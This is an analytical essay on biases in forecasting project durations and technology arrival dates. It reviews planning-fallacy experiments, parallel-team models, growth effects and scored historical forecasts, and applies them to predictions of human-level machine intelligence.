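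Even a meaningless number can influence an estimate. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a classic experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65. A laboratory's target date is more informative than a number on a wheel, but outsiders who start from it may adjust too little and carry the laboratory's optimism into their own forecasts.

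### Control over the task

People who can influence how fast a job goes may overestimate how much difference their effort will make. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which some participants could earn money for being among the fastest at a paper-folding task. These participants predicted shorter times than those without the reward, but took about as long.

The effect of control is harder to separate from the effect of wanting to finish quickly. In another study in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, people with a strong desire for control gave shorter predictions when they had a reason to want speed, even when predicting how long a bowl would take to fill with tap water, which they could not speed up.

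*The Planning Fallacy put into Context* (Morrissey, 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis, tested control more directly. Participants did a task they either could or could not control, then estimated how long a future task would take. Their estimates were shorter after the controllable task, and shorter than the time they actually took. But people who *felt* more in control did not give shorter estimates, and neither did people with a stronger desire for control, which conflicts with the tap-water result. The evidence that control shortens forecasts is therefore thin, and nobody has explained well how it would do so.

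If control does matter, it matters most for the head of a laboratory, who can hire people, buy computers and move staff between projects. A single survey respondent can do almost nothing to change when HLMI arrives.

The wish for speed could affect more forecasters, because it doesn't require control over the outcome. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a study of American football supporters who, throughout a 17-week season, overestimated how often their team would win, despite weekly feedback and even when accurate predictions could earn them money. An outside forecaster who wants a technology to arrive, or owns shares in a company developing it, may resemble those supporters more than a neutral observer. A forecaster who fears the technology could err in the other direction.

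### Misremembering how long things took

Planners may underestimate even when they consult the past. In 2005, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed what they call the memory bias account, which holds that people underestimate how long future tasks will take because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. If this is right, people should underestimate mainly familiar tasks, since they have no memories of unfamiliar ones to rely on.

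Several experiments fit that pattern. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report one in which pianists predicted how long they would take to play pieces from their own sheet music. The predictions were 48 percent too long for recently learned pieces, 11 percent too long for well-learned pieces and 19 percent too short for pieces they knew extremely well. In another experiment, people folded one, three or nine paper rabbits and then predicted how long three more would take. Those who had folded one overestimated the time, and the others underestimated it. Another possible reason, besides memory, is that practice leads people to think of a task as a few large chunks and lose sight of the small steps.

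Better evidence comes from correcting people's memories. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld told college students how long they had taken to count paper or write an essay before asking them to predict how long a similar task would take. This made their predictions more accurate, which the exercises in the tutorial experiment had not done. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) also found that people overestimate the length of tasks under two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting.

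Bad memory can't explain the tutorial experiment, however, because those students remembered their past behavior as worse than what they predicted and ignored those memories. The two explanations may apply to different questions. A person can misremember how many hours an essay took, and also remember perfectly well that they always hand essays in at the last minute but disregard it.

The memory bias account gives little reason to expect forecasters to predict too early a date for a technology that nobody has built. It suggests that people should overestimate how long unfamiliar tasks take, although a task like making a paper rabbit is a poor guide to forecasts that span decades. The account applies better to work that a laboratory repeats. An engineer who remembers the last product launch as smoother than it was will probably underestimate how long the next one will take. Forecasters who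 compare a new technology with earlier ones don't have to rely on memory, because they can look up when those technologies arrived.

### Understating a date to win approval

All the explanations so far assume that forecasters believe what they say. In 2003, Dan Lovallo and Kahneman argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that executives approve bad projects largely because of honest overoptimism. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, a comment on their article, replied that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get projects started. His main argument was that people learn from honest mistakes, and whole professions of specialists should certainly have done so, yet transport forecasters had kept making errors of the same size and frequency for 70 years. He added that interviews with forecasters supported a political explanation.

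The argument from learning is weaker than it looks, because people can repeat an error without lying. Large infrastructure projects commonly take 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to the start of operation, so a forecaster may retire or change jobs before the result is known. The tutorial students got quick, frequent feedback on their assignments and had nothing to gain from deceit, yet they kept making optimistic predictions. In an earlier study by Buehler and colleagues, telling students that researchers would check their predictions did not make the predictions less optimistic.

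Flyvbjerg later took a more moderate position in his 2009 article with Garbuio and Lovallo. They treat honest error and deception as complementary. Honest error is common where feedback is slow or unclear, and deception is common where the forecaster gains from approval, knows more than the person who grants it, and is unlikely to be held accountable for the result.

Rail and road projects illustrate the difference. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of traffic forecasts for 234 rail and road projects, in which deliberate slanting was a stated main cause of error for 25 percent of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Rail projects typically compete for limited government money, while road agencies tend to receive a block of funds to spend as they choose, so rail planners have more to gain from a flattering forecast. But governments also build roads more often, which gives road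 planners more chances to learn, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes.

Computer games are a cleaner case, and one about dates instead of costs. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, many game companies release titles often enough to know how long development takes, yet they keep announcing dates they miss. An early date discourages customers from buying a competitor's game in the meantime.

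How much lateness is due to deception remains uncertain. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a survey in which 66 percent of information technology professionals admitted to lying about cost or time estimates. But they conclude that deception is not well documented as the main cause for time predictions, partly because people who lie try to hide it.

A laboratory head who announces a date has much the same motives as a game company. An early date may attract investors and recruits and discourage customers from signing with a rival. Incentives can also favor late estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that waiters tend to overstate how long customers will wait for a table, because customers get angry when the wait is longer than promised. Laboratory heads would also add a margin if they expected to be penalized for every missed date. Survey respondents can't win funding with their answers. Some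 outside forecasters gain from a striking date if it sells books or consulting, but a strikingly late date can also attract attention.

### Why the lowest bid runs over

Choosing the lowest estimates leads to overruns even when the estimates are unbiased on average, as with the ten railway lines, and the overruns grow with the number of bidders. Suppose a job takes 100 hours whoever does it, and bidders' estimates follow a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 10 hours, so about two-thirds fall between 90 and 110. The lowest of five estimates averages about 88 hours, and the lowest of ten about 85, so a client who always picks the lowest bid will see overruns of about 13 percent with five bidders and 18 percent with ten. Economists call this the winner's curse. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that, for typical software projects with five to ten competing companies, it may make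 sense for a bidder to add about 15 percent to allow for it.

Low bidders may also know less. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study of 35 software companies, 17 of which took part in a preliminary phase where they could learn more about the project. Those 17 companies' bids were on average as much as 70 percent higher than the others. Low estimates are sometimes right, though. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also describe a study in which seven companies bid for and then built the same system. The lowest time estimate, only 18 percent of the median, came from the most competent company, which finished on time.

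Something similar may happen when investors choose which laboratories to fund. If they favor founders who promise results soonest, the people running laboratories will tend to be those whose estimates were too early, even if founders as a group are unbiased.

This effect doesn't apply to a survey's median, but selection could still influence who answers. People who expect machine intelligence soon may be more likely to become AI researchers, which would skew the whole group's forecasts early.

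Fame creates a selection effect among outside forecasters, so a reader who knows only the famous forecasts has a poor sample of outside opinion. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that forecasters who have successfully predicted a large change are on average the least accurate, because people who habitually make extreme forecasts occasionally succeed spectacularly but are more often wrong.

### What to expect from three kinds of forecaster

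The table applies each cause to a laboratory head announcing a date for their own lab's system, a researcher answering a survey about HLMI, and a forecaster with no part in the work. The entries are inferences from the experiments and project studies, none of which tested these three groups.

| Cause | Laboratory head | Survey respondent | Outside forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the plan, explaining away delays | Yes | Only if they imagine steps or excuse the field's past errors | Only if they adopt a laboratory's plan |
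| Forecasting one's own work | Yes | Hardly, since each contributes very little | No |
| Control over the task | Yes, if control matters at all | No | No, though a wish for speed may have a similar effect |
| Misremembering past tasks | For work the laboratory has done before | Little | Little |
| Understating a date for gain | Yes, unless missed dates are costly | No | Sometimes, in either direction |
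| Selection of early estimates | Yes, through funding | Possibly, through choice of career | Yes, among famous forecasters |

Every cause in the table applies to laboratory heads, and nearly all of them push toward early dates. The main pressure toward later dates is the harm of missing a date in public. The dates they announce for their own systems should therefore be too early clearly more than half the time. The experiments give no reliable estimate of how early, because the tutorial students' ratio of 1.24 came from an hour's work with a firm deadline. Company leaders' forecasts about AI since 2022 can be used to partly test whether such dates tend to be too early.

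No such prediction follows for the other two groups. Survey respondents may imagine the steps too easily, and may have joined the field because they were optimistic about it. But they are mostly observers, who tend to be more cautious than the people doing the work. These influences could cancel out, or they could make the forecasts too early or too late. Outside forecasters should do best when they ignore announced targets and look at how often comparable technologies arrived on time, though their dates could still be too late if this technology develops faster than the earlier ones did.

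Laboratory heads should also give earlier dates than survey respondents for the same event, but the gap wouldn't show which group was right. The tutorial observers, for example, gave later dates than the students but missed by at least as much. The prediction is also weaker when laboratory heads forecast the first success by *anyone*, because a rival may succeed by the date even if their own laboratory is late.

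## One team finishing versus anyone getting there first

A project ends when its last necessary step ends, but a technology arrives as soon as one of several attempts works. Every team can therefore underestimate how long its own work will probably take, and the technology can still arrive sooner than any of them planned.

### Adding up the steps

Planners often estimate how long a project will take by adding up the most likely duration of each step. The total is too short even when each duration is right. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with a drive to work that most often takes about 30 minutes. Heavy traffic and accidents raise the average to 40 minutes, because no drive is quick enough to make up for the slow ones. Someone who makes the drive 200 times a year might expect to spend 6,000 minutes on it, but would spend about 8,000.

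Most durations are right-skewed like this, with a long tail of slow cases, partly because a project that runs late has more time in which something else can delay it. For example, builders started the Sagrada Família church in Barcelona in 1883 and worked so slowly that the Spanish Civil War interrupted them.

This effect alone can produce a ratio as high as those in the project records. Suppose a device needs ten consecutive steps, each with a median duration of one year. The durations are lognormal, so their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of such steps take between 7 and 20 months. The most likely duration of one step is 0.78 years, so a planner who adds up ten of them gets 7.8 years, while the median total is about 11.2 years. The duration ratio is 1.43, close to the 1.48 for railways, although the planner wasn't optimistic about any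 step.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also describe a real software project with records for 443 tasks. More tasks finished early (215) than late (196), but all the tasks together took 3,130 hours instead of the predicted 2,723, an overrun of 15 percent.

Adding average durations would solve the problem, but planners find averages hard to judge. One common method estimates the average as (shortest + 4 × most likely + longest) / 6, which requires good guesses for the shortest and longest times. In one study, students gave ranges that should have contained the actual time for 98 percent of their programming tasks, but only 57 percent of the times fell within them.

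A survey respondent who pictures the steps to HLMI and adds up their most likely durations will make the same mistake as the planner. But the sum describes one team following one route, and several teams may be pursuing HLMI by several routes.

### The first of several teams

Let F(t) be the chance that a given team has succeeded by year t. If *n* equally capable teams work independently, the technology is still missing at year t only if all of them have failed so far:

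P(no arrival by t) = (1 − F(t))ⁿ

The median arrival is the year in which this probability falls to one half.

Suppose each team plans to finish in 10 years but actually takes a median of 15, a ratio of 1.5. Durations are independent and lognormal with the same log standard deviation of 0.5, so about two-thirds of teams would take between 9 and 25 years. A team working alone has a 21 percent chance of finishing within 10 years. With three teams, the chance that all of them miss the 10-year plan is 0.79³, or about 50 percent, so the median first arrival is about 10 years. With ten teams, it is 7.1 years.

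A forecaster who used the teams' own plan as the arrival date would therefore be about right with three teams and three years too late with ten. If the three teams were making parts of one machine that needed all three, the median wait for the last part would be 22.6 years. With the same optimism about the same kind of work, the ratio is 1.0 when only one of the three teams has to finish and 2.3 when all of them do.

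The gain from extra teams depends on how uncertain the work is. With a log standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the first of ten teams would take a median of 11.1 years, because no team would be likely to finish far ahead of the rest. Extra teams should therefore save more time on research that nobody has done before than on routine construction.

This makes a forecast wrong only if the forecaster imagines one team's path and treats the date that team would finish as the date the technology arrives. A forecaster who is asked when *anyone* will build HLMI may already have allowed for the number of teams.

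### Obstacles that every team shares

Real teams are not independent. AI laboratories use similar chips and read the same papers, and if the field lacks an essential idea, all of them lack it together. To represent this, we can split each team's duration into two parts:

ln(duration) = ln(15) + shared part + own part

The shared part is the same for every team, so the team with the luckiest own part finishes first. Adding teams doesn't reduce the shared part. If it accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the logarithms, the median first arrival with ten teams rises from 7.1 to about 10.6 years, slightly later than the teams planned. If everything were shared, ten teams would take 15 years, as long as one team.

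| Teams | Median arrival, independent | Chance within 10 years | Median arrival, 80% shared | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years | 21% | 15 years | 21% |
| 3 | 10.0 years | 50% | 12.4 years | 33% |
| 10 | 7.1 years | 90% | 10.6 years | 45% |

The 80 percent is only an illustration, and probably no one could measure the figure for HLMI in advance. But the table shows why counting laboratories is not enough. Ten laboratories waiting for the same missing idea may not be much faster than two or three trying different things.

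### Parallel research and patent races

Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied this question in the 1950s because the Air Force had to decide how many competing aircraft designs to fund. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, favored developing several designs at once when the desired advance was large, the best design was uncertain and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

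Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through Nelson's 1961 example of a fighter aircraft. A prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. It has a 40 percent chance of being a good design, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to finish. Otherwise, finishing it takes another 50 months and $100 million. With one prototype, the expected time is 58 months and the expected cost is $90 million. With two, the chance that neither is good falls to 0.6², or 36 percent, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The expected cost also falls, to $88 million, because the Air Force is less likely to pay for the slow design.

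Each additional prototype saves less time than the one before. With *n* prototypes, the expected time is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ months, so five bring it down to 42.3 months. No number of prototypes can bring it below 40, because every design needs at least 20 months of prototyping and 20 of development, just as the shared part affected every team in the earlier example.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one at a time. The Air Force could build a prototype, drop it if it proved bad and then build another. With up to three attempts, this takes an expected 65.7 months but costs $80.4 million. Finishing sooner therefore costs more, and Scherer found that running more attempts at once is worthwhile when the benefits are larger and when each attempt is less likely to work. In one of his calculations, the cheapest plan consists of 60 projects spread over six periods. Each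 project has a 5 percent chance of success, and there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will succeed.

If sponsors behave roughly this way, the technologies people want most will attract the most attempts, as when the United States simultaneously backed five methods of making atomic bomb material. A ratio taken from ordinary projects would then suit these technologies least. A niche technology with one underfunded team is much more like an ordinary project.

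The simplest models of patent races, in which firms compete to invent something first, imply an even larger effect. They assume that a firm is as likely to succeed in its first month as in its hundredth. If each of *n* independent firms has a chance *h* of succeeding in any short period, the expected wait is 1/(*nh*) periods, so ten firms take a tenth as long as one. In the lognormal example, ten teams cut the median wait by only about half. The difference comes from the assumption that the chance of success stays constant, which is plausible for a lucky discovery but not for a machine that takes years to build.

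Racing firms also tend to copy one another. Pankaj Tandon used a simple probability model of research to show that some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but that competing firms may duplicate too much. Firms using the same method are also likely to get stuck at the same point. A forecaster should therefore count different approaches rather than firms, especially since one large firm can try several.

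### Effort that grows or shrinks

The examples so far leave out changes in funding. Suppose a technology needs *E* years of work at today's rate, and the field's effort grows continuously at rate *g*. After *T* years, the field will have done (e^(*gT*) − 1)/*g* years' worth of work at today's rate. Setting this equal to *E* and solving for *T* gives the wait:

*T* = ln(1 + *gE*) / *g*

With *E* = 20 and *g* = 0.3 (about 35 percent growth a year), the wait is ln(7)/0.3 = 6.5 years. A forecaster who judged the amount of work correctly but assumed today's pace would forecast 20 years, and the duration ratio would be 0.32.

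Growth also reduces the effect of a planning error. If the technology needs 40 years of work instead of 20, the wait rises only from 6.5 to 8.5 years. A forecaster who allowed for growth but counted only half the work would have a ratio of 1.3 rather than 2.

Gottbrath, Bailin and other astronomers at the University of Arizona reached a similar result in a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They asked when to begin a long calculation if computers double in speed every 18 months. By their formula, a calculation that would take 1,000 months (83 years) on today's machine can finish in about 10 years, including the wait, if the researchers wait to buy a faster one. Doubling the size of the calculation adds only 18 months.

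When funding falls, the formula gives a later finish. If effort shrinks by 3 percent a year, work that would take 20 years at today's rate takes 30.5 years. At 5 percent, the field never quite finishes, because its total future effort approaches 20 years' worth at today's rate but never reaches it.

A technology can arrive later than forecast even if funding never falls. If effort grows at the same rate of 0.3 for three years and then stays level, the work takes 9.2 years. A forecaster who expected growth to continue would have said 6.5 years, so the actual time is 1.4 times the forecast. That error is about as large as a railway planner's, even though the forecaster judged the technical work correctly.

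Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied a slowdown of this kind in AI. They measured progress by the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents complete with a given reliability, a measure developed by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. For 50 percent reliability, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing power used for research and training also grew exponentially. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the task length.

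They then used OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of the 2029 that the past trend implies. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them takes place after the slowdown.

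Whitfill and colleagues tested one assumption of the model on two families of language models and found a reasonable fit, though they don't consider it decisive. They also assume that computing power, not research labor, limits the discovery of better algorithms. This second assumption rules out AI systems speeding up their own development without more computing power, so the model can't show how long the wait would be if they did.

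### Multiplying the steps to advanced AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the most pessimistic forecast based on required steps, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is close to HLMI. They listed ten things that would have to go right by 2043 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had.

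| What has to go right | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Researchers find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies produce good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry massively expands the supply of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
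| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still think transformative AGI is substantially more likely after 2043, so their doubt is mostly about when it will arrive.

The steps are correlated, because people will have much more reason to build chip factories once the algorithms have been invented. Multiplying the probabilities allows for this if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that theirs are. The probability they give for a massive expansion in chips and power would be much lower without that condition.

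Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubts that people can do this well. In 2016 he coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for arguments that reach a tiny probability by multiplying many stages. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2 percent by listing six hurdles and giving him a 50 percent chance of clearing each. After Trump cleared four, he had a 25 percent chance of clearing the last two by Silver's numbers, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Yudkowsky thinks such estimates go wrong because people who imagine a surprising success don't revise their other beliefs nearly as much as they would if they saw it happen.

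Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different problem that conditional probabilities don't fix, which is that success at one step can make up for failure at another. For example, better algorithms need fewer chips, and more capable AI can work with worse robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring every quantity to be above average. If each is equally likely to be above or below, that gives 1/2⁵, or about 3 percent, but the right answer is 50 percent.

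Sanders replied that their estimates already covered a wide range of computing needs, and that the figure for war was the chance that no war would delay AGI past 2043, not the chance of peace. Christiano accepted that the estimate of running costs allowed for very efficient algorithms, but then he couldn't see what the first two probabilities were supposed to measure. Both thought they differed mainly over how much AI would speed up its own development.

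Christiano's objection seems to me stronger than the one about correlation, because it affects the part of the list that matters most.

The probabilities of completing the five technical steps multiply to 1.1 percent, and those of avoiding the five disruptions multiply to 38 percent, so most of the pessimism comes from steps where one team's success can make up for another's failure. The disruptions are harder to dismiss, since a war or a depression could delay every laboratory at once. But the list includes only events that could delay AGI and none that could bring it forward, such as a war in which governments spend heavily on AI.

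There may also be other routes to the same result. In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that critics tend to find a fault in one design and conclude that the technology will fail, when it fails only if every design does. Some steps are bottlenecks, though. Gwern compares two ways of producing a human genome with chosen traits. One requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm over several generations, and probably only one procedure would work. The other assembles the DNA from scratch, and researchers can choose among several methods. Gwern expected DNA assembly to arrive first, although the stem-cell approach had a considerable head start.

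People also avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so listing more steps tends to lower the final estimate. Ten steps at 80 percent each multiply to only 11 percent. Yudkowsky had criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) and in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because they were much less likely. He also wanted to see more cases in which people had used the method, and whether it had helped, before anyone called it a fallacy.

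But counting routes can make a forecast too optimistic. Suppose a technology has ten independent routes, each with a 5 percent chance of working by some date. The chance that at least one works is 40 percent. A forecaster who gives each route 20 percent, because 5 percent seems too low, will get 89 percent. If the routes turn out to be variations on one idea, the true chance could be close to 5 percent.

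## Scoring old technology forecasts

A technology tends to arrive later if it takes more steps to build and sooner if more teams work on it, so reasoning about how people build technologies can't settle whether forecasts are usually too early or too late. Old forecasts should be better evidence, since many of their dates have passed. Several researchers have scored large collections of them, but most counted only how many forecasts were right, not whether the wrong ones were too early or too late. Careless counting can also make forecasts look biased when they aren't.

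### Events that have not happened yet

Suppose forecasters give unbiased median dates for 20 technologies, each 10 years away. The actual times are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.7, so about two-thirds fall between 5 and 20 years. A researcher who checks after six years will find that about five of the technologies have arrived. All five are early, because they were forecast to take 10 years, and their median duration ratio is about 0.43. If the researcher scores only these five, the forecasters would seem to overestimate arrival times by more than a factor of two.

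The cause is censoring, which also hid the four unfinished theses in the Waterloo study. Its effect shrinks slowly. After ten years, about half of the technologies have arrived, and their median ratio is 0.62. After 20 years, twice the forecast time, about 17 have arrived, and their median ratio is still 0.87.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, corrects for this by counting the pending cases too. A pending technology has no duration ratio yet, but its ratio must be higher than the elapsed time divided by the forecast time. In the example, 15 of the 20 must have ratios above 0.6. If the analyst knows how widely arrival times vary, they can estimate the median from the fact that a quarter of the technologies arrived within six years. The estimate is 9.6 years, close to the true 10.

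Real forecasts differ in age and length, so analysts often use the Kaplan–Meier method, which works through the ratios of actual to forecast time in order. Suppose three of five technologies arrived, at ratios of 0.5, 1.2 and 2.0, and two are still pending after 0.8 and 1.5 times their forecast times. The median of the three arrivals is 1.2. With the pending technologies included, one of the five arrives at 0.5, which leaves 80 percent still to come. At 1.2, the analyst can follow only three, because the record of one pending technology stops at 0.8. One of those three arrives, so the share still to come falls to two-thirds of 80 percent, or 53 percent. It doesn't drop below half until 2.0, so the estimated median is 2.0. Five cases are far too few for a real estimate, but they show how much leaving out pending technologies can lower the median.

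The method has trouble with technologies that never arrive. Suppose 6 of 20 forecasts concern things that nobody can build, and the other 14 have unbiased dates. About half of those 14 will arrive by their forecast dates, so only 7 of the 20 technologies will exist when the dates come due, and the forecasters will seem to have chosen dates that were too early. Their mistake was predicting that the other 6 would arrive at all, and adding 50 percent to every date would make the 14 good forecasts worse. An analyst can't tell the impossible technologies from the late ones until arrivals have stopped with some still missing, which might take several decades to notice.

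A simpler check, which doesn't require any durations, is to wait until each forecast comes due and count how many of the predicted events have happened. If the forecasts were unbiased medians, about half of the events should have happened, but few old forecasts were medians.

### Vague wording and missing forecasts

Many old forecasts don't make clear what would count as success. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. The internet and its precursors grew steadily from the late 1960s, so when the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people, and a scorer could reasonably call the forecast early, late or correct.

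Some forecasts seem to predict things that had already happened. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes another 1964 forecast that the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka seems to fit that description, and soldiers had been using it since 1942. The forecasters presumably meant something else, but it is unclear what.

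Another disputed grade was for the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". A person first orbited the Earth 12 years later. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) used a grading that counted the prediction as incorrect, and a commenter objected. The grade makes sense only if space travel means something like regular passenger trips, which is deployment rather than arrival.

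A collection of dated forecasts leaves out many of the pessimists, because people who think a technology is impossible seldom publish a date for it. It also leaves out technologies that nobody predicted. If one of those has arrived, forecasters were too slow to expect it, but there is no forecast to mark wrong.

The forecasts that people remember are an even worse sample. Collections of embarrassing quotations quote experts who dismissed flight or home computers and enthusiasts who promised flying cars. Open Philanthropy notes that people who think long-range forecasting works list forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list failures. In 2014 the press also widely praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for that year, but Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, knew of nobody who had measured their accuracy.

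Even unbiased forecasters can make striking errors in both directions. With 100 unbiased ten-year forecasts and the same spread as before, the five slowest technologies take more than 31 years and the five fastest take less than 3.2. All ten forecasts are off by a factor of more than three, but those for the slowest technologies look worse because they miss by at least 21 years, compared with no more than 10 for the fastest.

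To avoid picking favorites, Karnofsky assessed predictions by the "Big Three" science fiction writers, a phrase he vaguely remembered, after looking up who they were. He thought their record was fine. This method is better than searching for good or bad predictions, but the three writers aren't a random sample, and some may owe part of their fame to predictions that came true.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

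In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organization, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade these predictions. The top two grades were for predictions that had come true, the third for those that might still come true, and the bottom two for those that were wrong. A prediction counted as accurate if its average grade was second-best or higher.

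Fewer than half of the forecasts passed, and at least 55 to 60 percent of the innovations had not occurred by 2000. But in computing and communication, about 80 percent of the forecasts were right. Albright argues that forecasters in these fields had a trend to follow, because computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. The four best-rated predictions included business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation.

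The scale had no grade for an innovation that came much sooner than expected. An innovation predicted "by 2000" counted as a success whether it appeared in 1970 or 1999, so a forecast could fail only by being too early or by predicting something that would never happen. Albright's results therefore show the direction of the misses, but not how late the innovations were or how many will never arrive.

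Whether 55 to 60 percent late is a lot depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. If they meant the year 2000 as a median date, about 50 of the 100 innovations should have been late, and their record would be only slightly worse than expected. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, looked in the book for evidence of how confident they were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen by then, or that they gave most of them a chance of perhaps 65 to 90 percent.

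Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of the book's second list, of 25 less likely innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which implies chances between 17 and 83 percent. Anything on the first list should then have had a chance above 83 percent. On that reading, Kahn and Wiener expected at most about ten failures, and there were more than five times as many.

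This is the clearest evidence in the reviews that technology forecasters expected too much too soon. But it comes from one book, by Kahn and Wiener, who denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser points out that many of the items were ambiguous and that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did worse than their contemporaries would have.

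### Hits within 30 percent

A different scoring rule treats early and late arrivals alike. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30 percent of the predicted wait. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, which corresponds to a duration ratio between 0.7 and 1.3.

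Kott and Perconti report the study's success rates as 38 to 39 percent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 percent for longer ones. A low success rate is not evidence of bias. The table shows the success rates the same rule would give for forecasters whose median ratio is 0.67, 1 or 1.5, assuming the log standard deviation is 0.7 and every event eventually happens.

| Median duration ratio | Event too early to count | Hit | Event too late to count |
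|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 53% | 30% | 17% |
| 1.00 | 31% | 34% | 35% |
| 1.50 | 14% | 28% | 58% |

The hit rate stays between 28 and 34 percent, while the share of late misses more than triples. A review that reports only hits therefore can't show whether forecasters need to lengthen their timelines by half or shorten them by a third.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time needed as to underestimate it. They tested nine features of the forecasts, including the type of technology and where the forecast came from. Only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast was made had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts' forecasts were the most likely to name events that happened.

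The first study used about 300 forecasts, and the same group then enlarged the sample for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that analysts found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to assess but verified only 1,055. Short-term forecasts and those based on numerical trends again succeeded more often. The article gives success rates for the larger sample but doesn't separate early misses from late ones. The unverified half could matter, because technologies that arrived usually leave records, while those that quietly failed may not.

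Mullins, who had worked on both studies, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more and published the most detailed figures on timing errors. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The statistical analysis covered about 420 of them, and 36 percent of those succeeded. The table shows the difference between the actual and forecast dates for the five main methods.

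| Method | Forecasts scored | Events that had happened | Median timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 | 1.75 years late |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 | none |
| Models | 107 | 63 | none |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 64 | none |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 19 | 6 years early |

Across all methods, events occurred on average about one year earlier than forecast. Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts are equally likely to be too early and too late. However, the errors cover only the 236 events that had happened, and 186 of the roughly 270 misses have no date. The results are therefore not strong evidence against a planning fallacy in forecasting.

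Mullins partly guarded against censoring by leaving out forecasts that were too recent to judge. This keeps censoring from distorting the hit rates, because an event that hasn't happened by the end of its window is a miss whatever happens later. Censoring still distorts the timing errors, because the error for a very late event can't be measured until the event happens.

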